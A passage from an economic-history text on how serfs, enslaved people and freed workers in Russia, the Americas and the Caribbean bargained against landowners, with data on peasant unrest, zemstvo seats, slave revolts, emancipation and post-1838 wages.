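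The village community was collectively liable for these payments, and nobody could leave without paying off his share. Emancipation therefore gave serfs legal freedom but a much weaker outside option than the English villein had when he walked to another manor.

Each landowner had a year to draft a charter setting out the details of the settlement. Many used the charters to shrink the peasants' plots or move them to worse land. "Peace arbitrators", who were themselves nobles, were supposed to check the charters, but landowners could ostracise, denounce or assault an arbitrator who sided with peasants. The novelist Leo Tolstoy, an arbitrator in Tula province, wrote that landowners wanted to thrash him. There were 73,195 charters in force at the start of 1863, and about half had not been signed by the peasants.

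### More unrest, not less

Finkel and colleagues asked whether the 1861 reform had prevented revolt, as Alexander intended. They coded 3,615 events in 45 provinces between 1851 and 1871, using a chronicle of peasant protest from 1796 to 1917 that Soviet historians had compiled from police, court and ministry archives. State peasants and the smaller group on the royal family's land were the comparison group because the reform did not apply to them. A bad harvest or a change in record-keeping that affected all peasants alike would therefore not distort the result.

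The two most common kinds of protest were refusals, such as not working or not accepting a charter, and acts of theft or violence. The estimates imply the following rates.

| Events a year per million peasants | 1851–60 | 1861–62 | 1863–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, serfs and former serfs | 3.5 | 28.9 | 2.8 |
| Refusals, state and royal peasants | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Theft and violence, serfs and former serfs | 1.9 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
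| Theft and violence, state and royal peasants | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Refusals by former serfs rose roughly eightfold in the two years after the manifesto, while those by other peasants changed little. In Saratov province, about 9,000 peasants refused to plough their landlords' fields. In Podolia, more than 80,000 took part in disturbances before the army suppressed them.

The records are imperfect because the interior ministry reported on peasants more often between 1858 and 1863. Unrest among serfs was also already rising before 1861. But the same pattern appears in events taken mainly from political police files, and the relative increase in refusals was only about a fifth smaller when Finkel and colleagues used only 1858–60 as the baseline. The comparison with state peasants can't show how much serfs would have revolted if Alexander had kept serfdom, because state peasants were not serfs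 who might lose patience with serfdom, and they had no charter to refuse.

The stated motives connect the unrest with the reform more directly. Of the 387 events in 1861–62 that the chronicle attributes to liberation, 350 arose from dissatisfaction with its terms. Many peasants believed that the tsar had meant to give them more and that nobles were hiding the real manifesto. Protest over liberation was more common where fertile soil made the land worth fighting for. It also seems to have been more common where corvée prevailed, though this result depends on the statistical method. One possible reason is that the village community there was used to organising work together.

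Finkel and colleagues conclude that nobles captured the reform, when officials wrote it and again when landowners applied it, because the state was too weak to administer it without them. In *The Tocqueville Paradox*, Finkel and Gehlbach generalize this into a model in which people measure a reform against what the ruler promised. If local elites control how it is carried out, a more ambitious reform delivers more but also makes rebellion more likely.

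### Peasant seats in the zemstva

The law of 1864 established zemstva in 34 of the 50 provinces of European Russia. They could levy local taxes to fund services such as schools and health care. Rural landowners held 47 per cent of the seats in the district assemblies, urban property owners 12.5 per cent and peasant communities 40.5 per cent. Peasants had an absolute majority in only 8 of 365 districts. Even so, the economic historian Steven Nafziger found that districts with more peasant seats spent more on public services and taxed nobles more heavily.

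A commission in St Petersburg drafted the rules during the unrest, and the State Council, which advised the tsar on legislation, then revised them. No detailed records of the Council's deliberations survive, so in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) tried to infer from the seats how officials had responded to unrest. For each district, they calculated the share of years from 1851 to 1863 in which the chronicle records any disturbance. The average was 30 per cent, or about four of the 13 years.

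Districts with more unrest got fewer seats. The difference is small in a simple comparison that allows for soil, population and distance from Moscow. Districts at the 75th percentile of unrest had a share of seats about one percentage point lower than districts at the 25th. But the chronicle used to measure unrest misses some disturbances and includes trivial ones, and such errors tend to make a relationship look weaker than it is. Unrest and seats may also have had common causes.

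To get closer to a causal estimate, Dower and colleagues predicted unrest from the share of serfs in each district in 1858, then compared the predicted unrest with the peasants' share of seats. Past tsars had granted land and peasants to nobles for reasons that, they argue, were unrelated to the zemstva, so serfdom should have affected seats only by causing unrest. On this estimate, the same increase in unrest lowers the peasants' share from 48.3 to 38.5 per cent.

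This argument is vulnerable because seats depended partly on property. Nobles probably owned more land where serfs were numerous, so they might have received more seats there even if the peasants had been quiet. Dower and colleagues did not observe landownership directly, though their result held when they allowed for the official limits on peasant plots. They also repeated the analysis using religious division instead of serfdom, since it made unrest more likely and was almost unrelated to serfdom. The estimated effect was about three-quarters as large and just missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. We can be fairly confident that unrest did not win peasants extra seats. It probably reduced their share, but the loss of ten points is much less certain.

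Two areas with similar numbers of eligible nobles illustrate the pattern. In turbulent Solikamsk, in Perm province, officials gave landowning nobles more seats than there were nobles to fill them. In two quiet districts of Kazan province, where officials blamed the few disturbances on misunderstandings, they let peasants dominate the assembly.

### Why a lasting threat may win less than a passing one

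Most theories of why rulers share power would predict the opposite, since a group that revolts more easily should be able to demand more. The best-known exception is the theory in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), which is applied to nineteenth-century extensions of the vote such as the English reform of 1832. In this theory, elites extended the vote to prevent revolution because the poor would not have believed a promise of money. Elites have no reason to keep paying once the threat of revolt has passed. The vote lasts longer and gives the poor a say over later payments.

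This reasoning applies to people who can threaten revolution only occasionally. If people can threaten revolution nearly every year, the elite has to keep paying them, so they can trust its promise and don't need the vote as a guarantee.

Dower and colleagues adapt the theory to a ruler who can grant any share of representation. Suppose that there is one unit of income to divide each year. A revolution takes everything from the elite but permanently destroys 30 per cent of income, so the peasants would have 0.7 a year for ever. If they value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, that is worth 7 units today. Each year, revolution is possible with probability q, and when it is, the elite can offer the peasants the whole unit. In all other years, peasants without representation get nothing.

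| Chance of a credible threat each year (q) | Value of keeping the peace without representation | Value of revolution | Representation needed to prevent revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 7 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 7 | none |

Representation here means the chance that peasants control how the income is divided in a given year. They will keep the peace only if they expect to receive the income in at least two-thirds of future years. If threats secure it in only one year in ten, representation has to provide nearly all of the rest, but if they secure it in seven, the elite can keep power by paying. The figures here follow Dower and colleagues' version because, according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected the first proposition of their original paper.

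The zemstvo seats fit this prediction, but the evidence on school openings does not. If rebellious peasants received fewer seats because the elite could buy them off, unrest should have brought more spending, above all in districts without a zemstvo, where peasants had no representation. Dower and colleagues tested this with the number of rural schools opened between 1860 and 1880. In districts without a zemstvo, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of years with unrest was associated with about 0.09 fewer new schools per thousand rural people, against an average of 0.27 across all districts. In zemstvo districts the decrease was about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Schools are only one form of spending, and most districts without a zemstvo were in borderlands that differed in other ways, but these results show no sign that frequent revolt brought peasants money in place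 of seats.

Dower and colleagues think it more likely that officials feared seats would help rebellious peasants organise. The unrest of 1861 had just given them reason to expect that concessions would encourage revolt. The central state also paid much of the cost of suppressing revolts, so officials may have wanted to give local nobles more control, and so more reason to keep order.

### Local refusals and the fear of a general rising

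Acemoglu and Robinson's theory concerns a revolution that could overthrow the elite, whereas the Russian data count any recorded disturbance in a district. Only about a quarter of refusals involved more than one village or county. A district could therefore have unrest for years without threatening the regime, so frequent unrest may not be the lasting threat that the theory describes.

Nobles could not farm their estates without peasants' labour, but peasants withdrew it estate by estate, usually over the terms of their own charter. One landowner might lose his harvest while his neighbours brought in theirs. He could call for soldiers, mostly at the state's expense, so he had less reason to give way. The government used more than 80 regiments against the disturbances. This was a heavy burden for an army that had just lost one war and was fighting another in the Caucasus, but the soldiers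 obeyed. In 1917, when soldiers stopped obeying, peasants seized the nobles' land.

The fear of a general rising helped persuade Alexander to free the serfs, but the local revolts that followed did not win them better terms across the country. In nine western provinces, former serfs did get substantially more land and easier payments after 1863, when Polish nobles there rebelled against Russian rule and the government wanted the peasants on its side.

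## Enslaved workers and the owners who gained from their importance, 1700 to 1888

The former serfs of Russia's western provinces won better terms when their landlords fell out with the government. Enslaved people in the Americas also made their largest gains when the powerful were in conflict with one another. At other times, the importance of their work mostly strengthened their owners. Planters used the wealth from sugar and cotton to win influence in legislatures, and governments sent soldiers when slaves revolted.

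The law treated an enslaved person as property that an owner could sell, mortgage or leave to an heir. Children inherited their mothers' enslaved status.

### How much depended on enslaved workers

From the 1750s to the 1820s, sugar was usually Britain's most valuable import. Most of it came from Caribbean colonies where enslaved Africans and their descendants planted, cut and boiled the cane. In the 1780s the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, supplied around 40 per cent of Europe's sugar and more than half of its coffee. Cotton later became even more important. According to CCCOnline's *The Rise of “King” Cotton*, the United States produced two billion pounds of cotton in 1860, which made up more than 60 per cent of the country's exports. British mills bought about four-fifths of their raw cotton from the United States.

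| Place and date | Enslaved people | Share of population | Main exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue, 1789 | 450,000 to 500,000 | nearly 90% | sugar, coffee |
| Jamaica, about 1831 | just over 300,000 | over 80% | sugar, rum, coffee |
| Slave states of the US, 1860 | 3.95 million | 32% | cotton |
| Brazil, 1872 | 1.5 million | 15% | coffee |

Slaves were also a huge store of wealth, worth more than all American railways and factories together, according to the historians Beckert and Rockman. *The Value of the Stock of Slaves* (2013) gives a commonly repeated figure of $3 billion for their total value at the start of the Civil War, or about $760 a person. In research reported by Chicago Booth, the economists Richard Hornbeck and Trevon Logan estimate that each slave produced about $60 a year for the owner. If both figures are right, owners earned about 8 per cent a year on the value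 of their slaves.

Hornbeck and Logan also estimate that even $100 a year was generally too little to persuade freed people to accept the gang labour used under slavery. The work therefore cost each enslaved person at least $40 a year more than it earned the owner. Across four million people, that loss came to about 4 per cent of national output.

About a quarter of white southern households owned slaves in 1860, and the largest owners were very rich. *The Wealth in Slaves* (elektratig, 2007) quotes historian Robin Einhorn's figure that 8,000 people with at least 50 slaves each owned a million slaves in total. Two out of three Americans worth $100,000 or more lived in the South, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *The Economics of Slavery*.

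Historians disagree about how far the wider economy depended on slavery. Hansen (2014) notes that exports were only about 9 per cent of American output. Cotton provided about 23 per cent of southern income, and the South earned 26 per cent of the nation's income, so cotton came to about 6 per cent of national income. But enslaved workers also grew other crops, built railways and kept house. *Economics of slavery in the United States*, an encyclopedia article, cites a later estimate that enslaved workers produced 12.6 per cent of national output, about the same as their share of the population.

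In *Slavery and Anglo‐American capitalism revisited* (2020), the economic historian Gavin Wright argues that slavery was vital to British commerce in the eighteenth century but that neither Britain nor the United States needed it by the nineteenth. *Slavery and British Industrialisation* describes work by David Eltis and Stanley Engerman that rejects the claim that Britain needed slavery to industrialise. In *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy* (2022), Wright doubts that the South grew more cotton under slavery than free family farmers would have grown on the same land.

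These arguments concern the need for slavery, which is different from the need for the workers. Settlers might have replaced slaves over several decades, but nobody could have replaced them during a harvest. Cotton exports passed their 1859 level by 1871, after emancipation, so growing cotton evidently did not require slavery. But losing their slaves would have been a disaster for the planters whatever happened to cotton production, because slaves made up so much of their wealth.

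### Seats in Congress and Parliament

Under the United States Constitution of 1787, each state's seats in the House of Representatives depended on its free population plus three-fifths of its slaves, who had no vote. Southern delegates had wanted to count slaves in full, which would have given white southerners still more seats, while some northerners wanted to leave them out.

The three-fifths clause gave Virginia six extra seats in the House of Representatives after the 1790 census. The state had about 455,000 free people and 293,000 slaves, so it counted as having about 631,000 people and received 19 seats, at one for every 33,000. If only free people had been counted at the same ratio, it would have received 13, the same number as Pennsylvania, which had about 431,000 free people and very few slaves.

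A state's number of votes for president depended on its number of seats in Congress. Thomas Jefferson, a Virginian slaveholder, would probably have lost the election of 1800 to John Adams without the votes that the clause added. Presidents who owned slaves while in office served for about 50 of the 72 years before 1861. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to discuss petitions against slavery.

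British planters had no such clause, so they used money and connections. Many lived in Britain on the income from estates they seldom or never visited, and some bought seats in Parliament for boroughs with few voters. Together with the sugar merchants, they formed a group known at the time as the West India interest, which could count on several dozen members of the House of Commons in the late eighteenth century. Parliament taxed foreign sugar more heavily than colonial sugar, which made British consumers pay more. It did not end the slave trade until 1807, although the Commons had voted in 1792 to end it gradually.

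In both countries, the economy's dependence on enslaved workers gave their owners more political leverage. The American arrangement was more extreme because a larger enslaved population gave slaveholders more seats.

### The failure of cotton diplomacy

Southern politicians believed that cotton also gave them power abroad. In 1858 James Henry Hammond, a senator from South Carolina, declared that cotton was king and that England would collapse if it went three years without any. When eleven slave states left the Union in 1860–61 and formed the Confederacy, planters and merchants held back cotton from export. The Confederate government encouraged them but did not formally ban exports. It expected Britain and France to recognise the new country, and perhaps to break the Union navy's blockade, to get cotton.

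British imports of American cotton fell from 1.2 billion pounds in 1860 to 28 million in 1862, a drop of almost 98 per cent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Slavery Hurt the U.S. Economy*. By the end of 1862 nearly half a million people in the cotton districts of northern England depended on relief, but neither Britain nor France recognised the Confederacy.

Mills had large stocks of cotton from the bumper crops before the war, so the threat took more than a year to hurt them. By 1864 imports from India had filled much of the gap, although cotton remained expensive. Britain also bought grain from the North and had no wish to fight the United States. It would have found it harder to side with slaveholders once the Union was fighting to end slavery.

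The Confederates judged their power by how much cotton Britain used and paid too little attention to how easily Britain could replace it. They also could not wait as long as their customers could, because they needed to sell cotton to buy weapons, and the blockade grew tighter the longer they kept it at home.

### How owners kept control

In Jamaica fewer than one person in ten was white, and the enslaved majority could not count on gaining anything by working. Their owners therefore needed constant force. They whipped people for slow work or disobedience, and laws helped them by making almost every white person a possible guard.

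South Carolina created slave patrols in 1704, and other colonies followed. Groups of white men rode at night, searched cabins for weapons and whipped people they caught away from home without a written pass. Because slavery was tied to African descent, a stranger could challenge any Black person on the road. This made running away dangerous even when no owner or overseer was near.

Owners had a reason to fear literacy, since a slave who could write could forge a pass. Several southern states banned teaching slaves to read or write. Many tightened their rules on schooling, preaching and meetings after the enslaved preacher Nat Turner led a revolt in Virginia in 1831 that killed about 55 white people. W. E. B. Du Bois, in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), wrote that nine-tenths of American slaves could neither read nor write and that most lived on isolated plantations. He thought any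 mass movement among them was bound to start slowly.

Owners sold slaves both for profit and as punishment. Between 1790 and 1860 owners and traders moved about a million people from the older southern states to the cotton lands further west and south, mostly by selling them. Slaves who caused trouble risked being separated from their children, parents or spouses. In the model of coercion described earlier, trade tends to make slaves worse off because it moves them to employers who gain more from their effort and so coerce them harder.

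Wallace Turnage, a slave from North Carolina whose story appears in a 2008 article in The New York Review of Books, experienced most of these methods. His owner sold him at fourteen to a plantation in Alabama, 700 miles from his mother. He ran away three times between 1860 and 1862, and each time his captors returned him to be whipped. On his fourth attempt he almost reached Union soldiers about 120 miles away before Confederate cavalry caught him. His owner then sold him to Mobile, on the coast, and he escaped from there in August 1864, when Union forces were only 30 miles away.

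Governments backed the patrols. Britain kept troops in its Caribbean colonies, and the United States Constitution promised the states federal help against "domestic violence", which included slave revolts. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, federal officers could order people in states without slavery to help catch runaways. Owners therefore shared the work and expense of coercion with people who had no slaves.

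### What slowdowns and flight could win

Enslaved workers could still cost their owners money. They worked slowly, broke tools, claimed to be ill or hid in the woods for a few days, sometimes at the busiest time of year. An overseer who needed to get the crop in might bargain with them rather than whip them again.

Some bargains between enslaved workers and owners became customs. In the rice districts of South Carolina and Georgia, enslaved workers usually had a fixed task for the day and could use the remaining time for themselves. In Jamaica, enslaved workers grew most of their own food on separate plots and sold the surplus at Sunday markets. These customs gave them a little income and independence, but also saved owners money on supervision and food.

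Around 1789, slaves at the Santana sugar mill in Brazil killed the overseer, fled into the forest with parts of the machinery and left the mill idle for about two years. They then sent the owner a written peace treaty that demanded Fridays and Saturdays to work for themselves and a say in choosing overseers. The owner pretended to accept and had the leaders arrested. The slaves had stopped production for longer than most modern strikes last, but no court would have enforced the agreement, so the owner could break it without penalty.

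The Jamaican Maroons, communities of escaped slaves and their descendants, won an agreement that lasted. After years of war in the mountains, the British signed treaties in 1739 and 1740 that recognised the Maroons' freedom and gave them land. In return, the Maroons promised to hand over new runaways and help put down revolts. They gained more than the people at Santana because they were armed and hard to reach, but their treaties made escape more difficult for everyone still enslaved.

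Few enslaved people escaped permanently in normal times. Owners across the United States reported only 803 escaped slaves to the 1860 census, about one in 5,000 enslaved people. Even if the true number was several times higher, owners could easily have survived the loss.

### Saint-Domingue, 1791 to 1804

The one revolt that destroyed a slave society began in Saint-Domingue in August 1791. Slaves across the northern plain killed owners, burned cane fields and ruined hundreds of plantations within weeks. They greatly outnumbered the free population. Many had been born in Africa, and some had probably been soldiers there.

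The colony's free people were already fighting among themselves. White colonists disagreed about the French Revolution and how much independence they wanted. The roughly 30,000 free people of colour, some of whom owned plantations and slaves, demanded equal rights with whites. The French government granted these rights in 1792 because it needed allies. From 1793 France was at war with Britain and Spain, which both sent forces into the colony.

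Black soldiers could now fight for any of several powers. Spain gave arms and commissions to rebel leaders, including Toussaint Louverture, a former slave. The French commissioner Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, short of troops, first offered freedom to slaves who would fight for France and then, in August 1793, declared everyone in the northern province free. In February 1794 the government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies. Louverture joined the French soon afterwards, and his army helped drive out the Spanish and the British.

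Napoleon tried to reverse this in 1802 by sending a large army, which captured Louverture by a trick and shipped him to France, where he died. When news arrived that the French were restoring slavery in Guadeloupe, Black officers who had been cooperating with them switched sides. Yellow fever killed French soldiers faster than Napoleon could replace them, and a new war with Britain cut off their supplies. The survivors left in late 1803, and on 1 January 1804 the victors declared Haiti independent.

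Refusal to work seems to have contributed least to emancipation in Saint-Domingue. The revolt wrecked sugar production and ruined the planters, but they responded by seeking foreign armies to restore slavery. Sonthonax, the French commissioner, freed the slaves because he needed soldiers. Jamaica had a similarly large enslaved majority, but its revolts never overcame the British army, so numbers alone were not enough. The decisive difference was that the slaves of Saint-Domingue acquired an army, which they could build only because France, Spain, Britain and the colonists were fighting one another.

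Winning did not give most former slaves a voice in government. Louverture needed exports to pay for weapons, so he ordered people back to the plantations to work under military discipline for a share of the crop. Later rulers tried similar rules. Many Haitians eventually obtained small farms, but soldiers continued to run the state. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs to compensate the former planters in exchange for recognising the country. It later reduced the total to 90 million.

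### Jamaica, 1831 to 1832

The Jamaican revolt began much more like a strike. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, believed that the king or Parliament had already granted freedom and that the planters were hiding it. Russian peasants had a similar belief about the tsar's manifesto thirty years later. Sharpe used prayer meetings to spread a plan for slaves to refuse to return to work after the Christmas holiday of 1831 unless their owners paid them wages.

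The timing was good because the sugar harvest was about to begin, and cane loses its value if it is left too long before or after cutting. But some of Sharpe's followers had prepared to fight, and on 27 December people set fire to an estate near Montego Bay. As many as 60,000 slaves may have taken part, about a fifth of those on the island. They had few guns, and British troops, the local militia and Maroons crushed the main revolt within weeks. The rebels killed about 14 white people. Soldiers and militia killed some 200 slaves during the fighting, and the courts had more than 300 executed, including Sharpe.

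The strike won nothing in Jamaica, but it had greater effects in Britain. White mobs in Jamaica blamed the missionaries and destroyed their chapels, and some missionaries sailed home and told large audiences what they had seen. Several officials in London concluded that slavery would lead to repeated revolts. The Reform Act of 1832, which Acemoglu and Robinson explain by elites' fear of revolution at home, abolished many of the small boroughs that planters had used to enter Parliament. In 1833 opponents of slavery sent Parliament petitions with well over a million signatures. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act that August, about 20 months after the first fires.

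Historians differ on how much the revolt hastened abolition. British campaigners had been demanding it for years, and a reformed Parliament might well have passed it anyway. The revolt probably helped by making delay look dangerous. It could do so because many British voters already opposed slavery, and because the people who paid for the troops did not receive the sugar profits. Earlier revolts, including a large Jamaican one in 1760, had not led to abolition.

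The terms of British emancipation reflected the slave owners' continuing influence. Parliament gave them £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending, for some 800,000 enslaved people, or about £25 per person. Nearly half of the money went to owners who lived in Britain. The enslaved people received no money and had to work for their former owners for several more years as unpaid "apprentices".

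### Du Bois's general strike, 1861 to 1865

When the American Civil War began, many white southerners thought slavery was a military advantage. Du Bois quotes an Alabama newspaper that argued in 1861 that the Confederacy could put 600,000 of its five million white people into the army because slaves would go on growing food and cotton. The Union, the newspaper said, would have to take its soldiers from farms and factories. The Confederate army also used slaves to build fortifications, haul supplies and cook.

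This made the Confederacy depend heavily on people who wanted it to lose. On 24 May 1861, three slaves who had been building Confederate defences reached Fortress Monroe, a Union base in Virginia. General Benjamin Butler refused to send them back. He told his superiors that the Confederates could hardly have built their gun batteries without such workers, and that he needed labourers too. By the end of July, about 900 people had come to the fort. Others went to Union lines wherever the army advanced, although some commanders returned them to their owners.

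Du Bois called slaves' withdrawal of labour during the American Civil War a general strike. In his account, they waited until it was clear that the Union army would not return them to their owners, then stopped working for the planters and worked for the Union instead. He wrote that the strike "involved directly in the end perhaps a half million people" and supplied 200,000 soldiers, and he believed it decided the war.

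| Group | Number | Share of all slaves in 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the general strike, according to Du Bois | about 500,000 | 13% |
| Slaves who reached some form of freedom during the war | 600,000 to 700,000 | 15 to 18% |
| People still in slavery until the end of the war or later | about 3.3 million | 83% |
| Black soldiers and sailors in Union forces | about 198,000 | includes free men |

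The second and third rows are estimates from The New York Review of Books, which takes the range from the historian David Blight. The last row is the sum of the National Archives' counts of about 179,000 soldiers and 19,000 sailors. Du Bois was therefore nearly right about the number of men, but not all of them were strikers, since perhaps a quarter of the soldiers were free men from the North.

In *Who Freed the Slaves?* (1995), James McPherson objects that the war was the essential condition of emancipation and that Union armies freed most of those who gained freedom before it ended. The army came to them more often than they escaped to it. People could be enslaved again when the army retreated. Kentuckians seized and sold many of those who had followed Union troops out of Alabama and Tennessee in 1862.

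*DuBois's “General Strike”*, an essay on nonsite.org, accepts Du Bois's central claim that half a million people transferred their labour and that the Union could not have won without them. It disputes his view that the North had no intention of touching slavery. Republicans had been predicting for years that slaves would run to a Union army, and the government told Butler within days to keep the fugitives and employ them. In August 1861 Congress took away owners' rights to slaves they had used in the rebellion, and in early 1862 it forbade soldiers to return fugitives.

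This correction also helps to explain why flight worked. In 1860 a runaway from Virginia had to reach the North and then avoid capture there. By 1862 the Union army might be a few miles away, ready to employ and feed runaways and sometimes pay them. This made escape a much better option, and it meant that each departure took a worker from the owner's side and gave one to the Union. President Abraham Lincoln said of Black troops that they weakened the enemy while strengthening the Union.

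Some former slaves did strike in the usual sense. In Union-occupied parts of the Mississippi valley and Louisiana, they refused to work on the old terms, often on the plantations where they had been enslaved, and forced planters to sign wage contracts. In Louisiana, General Nathaniel Banks first tried to send people back to the plantations under half-military rules. Du Bois reports that this failed because they objected to the conditions, and that Banks then chose Black investigators to report on what was needed. On the sea islands of South Carolina, where the owners had fled, most people stayed and worked for themselves. According to the Freedmen and Southern Society Project's *Free at Last*, this annoyed a Union general who had hoped to employ them as military labourers.

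Enlisting gave enslaved people a stronger claim to freedom than their labour had. Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 did not apply to Kentucky, a slave state that stayed in the Union, but a slave there could become free by joining the army. The African American Civil War Museum's *United States Colored Troops History* lists 23,703 Black enlistments in Kentucky, more than in any other state except Louisiana. Black soldiers also protested against receiving $10 a month while white soldiers got $13, and Congress agreed to equal pay in 1864. When members of Lincoln's own party urged him that summer to give up emancipation for peace, he replied that Black soldiers were risking their lives for a promise of freedom, and that he had to keep it.

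McPherson concludes that Lincoln, as commander of the armies, freed the slaves. A reply on the Cambridge Blog argues that emancipation would not have happened without the slaves' own resistance. Both could be right, because an event can have several necessary conditions. Slaves had almost nowhere to run before the war, and the Union might have lost or settled for peace with slavery without the work and enlistment of Black people. Of the four factors, division among the powerful came first and made the others effective. Refusal of work mattered more than it had in Haiti, and bearing arms gave Black men a claim on the government that labour alone had not. The size of the enslaved population mattered mainly because the Confederacy relied so heavily on enslaved people.

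Congress paid owners in Washington, D.C., in 1862, but most American owners received no compensation for the people they had enslaved. They kept their land or soon recovered it. Black people's political rights also remained uncertain. *Slave Emancipation Through the Prism of Archives Records* (Reidy, 1997) describes a January 1865 petition in which Black residents of Nashville asked a convention of Tennessee Unionists for the right to vote and to testify in court, citing their loyalty and military service. The convention moved to abolish slavery in the state but did not give them the vote.

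### Brazil in 1888

Brazil ended slavery without a civil war, so its case helps test whether mass flight could succeed by itself. By 1887 the number of slaves had fallen to about 720,000, roughly 5 per cent of the population. Laws had freed the children of slave mothers from 1871 and people over sixty from 1885, and many others had bought or otherwise obtained their freedom. But coffee, the country's main export, still depended heavily on slaves in several provinces.

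In 1886 and 1887 thousands of enslaved workers walked off the coffee estates of São Paulo. Abolitionists hid them, and railway workers helped them reach the port of Santos, where the authorities rarely pursued them. In October 1887 army officers asked the government to stop using soldiers to hunt runaways. Many planters then freed their remaining slaves in exchange for a promise to stay for the harvest. On 13 May 1888 Brazil's parliament abolished slavery with immediate effect, without compensating owners or giving land to the people it freed.

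Refusal to work was more important here than in any of the earlier cases, and the slaves needed few weapons. But flight on this scale depended on allies in the towns and an army that no longer wanted to enforce slavery. São Paulo's planters also had less need of slaves by then, because the province was paying the passage of Italian immigrants to replace them, and some planters gave way partly for this reason.

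Few of the people the law freed could use the vote to improve their position. An electoral reform in 1881 had barred new voters who could not read or write, which excluded almost all freed people, and Brazil did not give illiterate people the vote until 1985.

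## Freed workers in the Caribbean and the American South, 1838 to 1965

Planters in the British Caribbean in 1838 and the American South in 1865 still needed the people who had just been freed, unlike the Brazilian coffee planters who were turning to Italian immigrants. Freed people could now refuse to work for the planters, but the planters kept or soon regained control of legislatures, courts and police. They used this control to make the alternatives to plantation work worse, so that freed people would accept low wages.

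### How Caribbean planters closed the exits

When full freedom came on 1 August 1838, workers began leaving the sugar estates at once, and in many colonies half or more had gone by early autumn. Many came back by spring for lack of other work, but wages had jumped. Wages stayed high until about 1845 and were back to their pre-emancipation level by 1848. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, attribute the fall to "legal coercion", meaning the use of laws, courts and police to stop freed people from farming for themselves.

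Freed people expected to keep the cottages and food plots they had used as slaves, but planters made these conditional on good behaviour. Planters evicted workers who left in mid-season or refused to work about 90 hours a week during the harvest, and destroyed the crops on their plots. Workers who obeyed had to neglect their own crops, which ripened at the same time as the cane. New "tenancy at will" laws, which let a landlord evict a tenant at any time, soon made these evictions legal.

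Freed workers struggled to get land of their own. The Crown owned 83 per cent of Trinidad and did not sell it until large numbers of indentured workers, bound by contract to one employer, had arrived from India. Elsewhere governments sold land only in large lots or at high prices, and banned peasants from pooling their money to buy an estate. According to *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (2016), a later draft of the same study, a smallholder with five acres could pay more tax than a planter with 500. After 1869, Jamaica's government repossessed 18,000 acres of smallholdings for unpaid taxes.

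Many people farmed without permission on abandoned estates or Crown land. Jamaica had about 10,000 such squatters in 1844 and perhaps 40,000 by the mid-1860s. Every colony repeatedly tightened its trespass and vagrancy laws. Local magistrates, often former plantation overseers, treated trespass as theft, so a peasant could be jailed for entering an abandoned estate.

Governments also made workers easier to replace by paying for immigration. Between 1838 and 1913, net immigration of indentured workers, mostly from India, came to 230,000 in Guyana, 124,000 in Trinidad and 37,000 in Jamaica.

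### Wages and jail in 14 sugar colonies

Between 1838 and 1913 the price of sugar fell by three quarters, but wages in the sugar colonies showed no relation to it. Normally, when the price of a crop falls, so do the wages of the people who grow it. Dippel and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which planter and worker bargain over what the worker produces.

Suppose a worker produces sugar worth 12 and could earn 2 on the poor land that the law leaves open to him. If his wage is 2 plus a quarter of the difference between the two amounts, he earns 4.5. When the price of sugar falls by a third, his output is worth only 8 and his wage drops to 3.5. But cheap sugar also drives some planters out of business. Those who remain have less influence over the government and must split the cost of policing the land among fewer people, so they coerce workers less. If the worker can now earn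 4 on better land, his wage rises to 5 even though sugar is still cheap.

To test the model, Dippel and colleagues collected wages, jailings and exports for 14 colonies from the "Blue Books" that colonial governments sent to London each year. They measured planters' strength by sugar's share of exports. All 14 colonies depended on sugar in 1838. By 1913 Barbados, Antigua and three others still did, while Grenada, Dominica and three others had given it up. The table converts their estimates for the whole period into percentages.

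| What happened to sugar, 1838–1913 | Effect of lower prices on wages | Effect of weaker planters on wages | Combined effect on wages | Change in jailings per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed dominant | −21% | 0 | −21% | 0 |
| Lost about half of exports | −21% | +27% | 0 | −29% |
| Disappeared | −21% | +55% | +22% | −54% |

Rising wages might have caused the planters' decline instead of resulting from it. Dippel and colleagues therefore looked for causes of decline that planters could not control. One was how much of a colony's land suited sugar cane. Another was hurricanes, which wrecked sugar mills in the Virgin Islands in 1848, 1852, 1867 and 1871. Sugar was so cheap that indebted planters did not rebuild them. Estimates based only on these causes were close to the original estimates.

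Geography made the biggest difference after emancipation. As VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options* explains, Barbados is low and flat, and plantations owned more than 95 per cent of it. On neighbouring St Vincent, cane grew only near the coast, and 70 per cent of the land still belonged to the Crown, much of it fertile hills. The hills hardly mattered before 1838 because enslaved people could not use them. Afterwards, the freed people of St Vincent settled there, while those of Barbados had no such land to move to.

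The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In the 2015 paper, the complete collapse of sugar raises wages by 55 per cent. In the 2016 draft it doubles them, and in VoxEU's summary of a 2017 version, halving the plantations' economic power raises wages by 60 per cent. Jailings are also a rough measure of coercion, because the Blue Books do not give the reasons for them and jailing figures may not capture evictions or unfair taxes. The hills of St Vincent would have given freed people a living even under equally harsh policing, so some of the wage gain probably came from the land itself.

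Freed people who bought farms also gained some political leverage, because the right to vote often depended on owning land. Jamaica had about 2,000 freeholds in 1838 and 50,000 in 1860. By mid-century the planters had lost their majority in its assembly to a party of merchants and professionals, many of whom earned their living from the peasant economy. In October 1865, a trespass case over grazing on an abandoned estate set off a riot at the courthouse in Morant Bay. Troops killed hundreds of people in reprisal, and the assembly voted to abolish itself, leaving Jamaica under direct British rule from 1866. Elites in several other colonies also gave up their elected assemblies rather than let smallholders' votes decide who sat in them.

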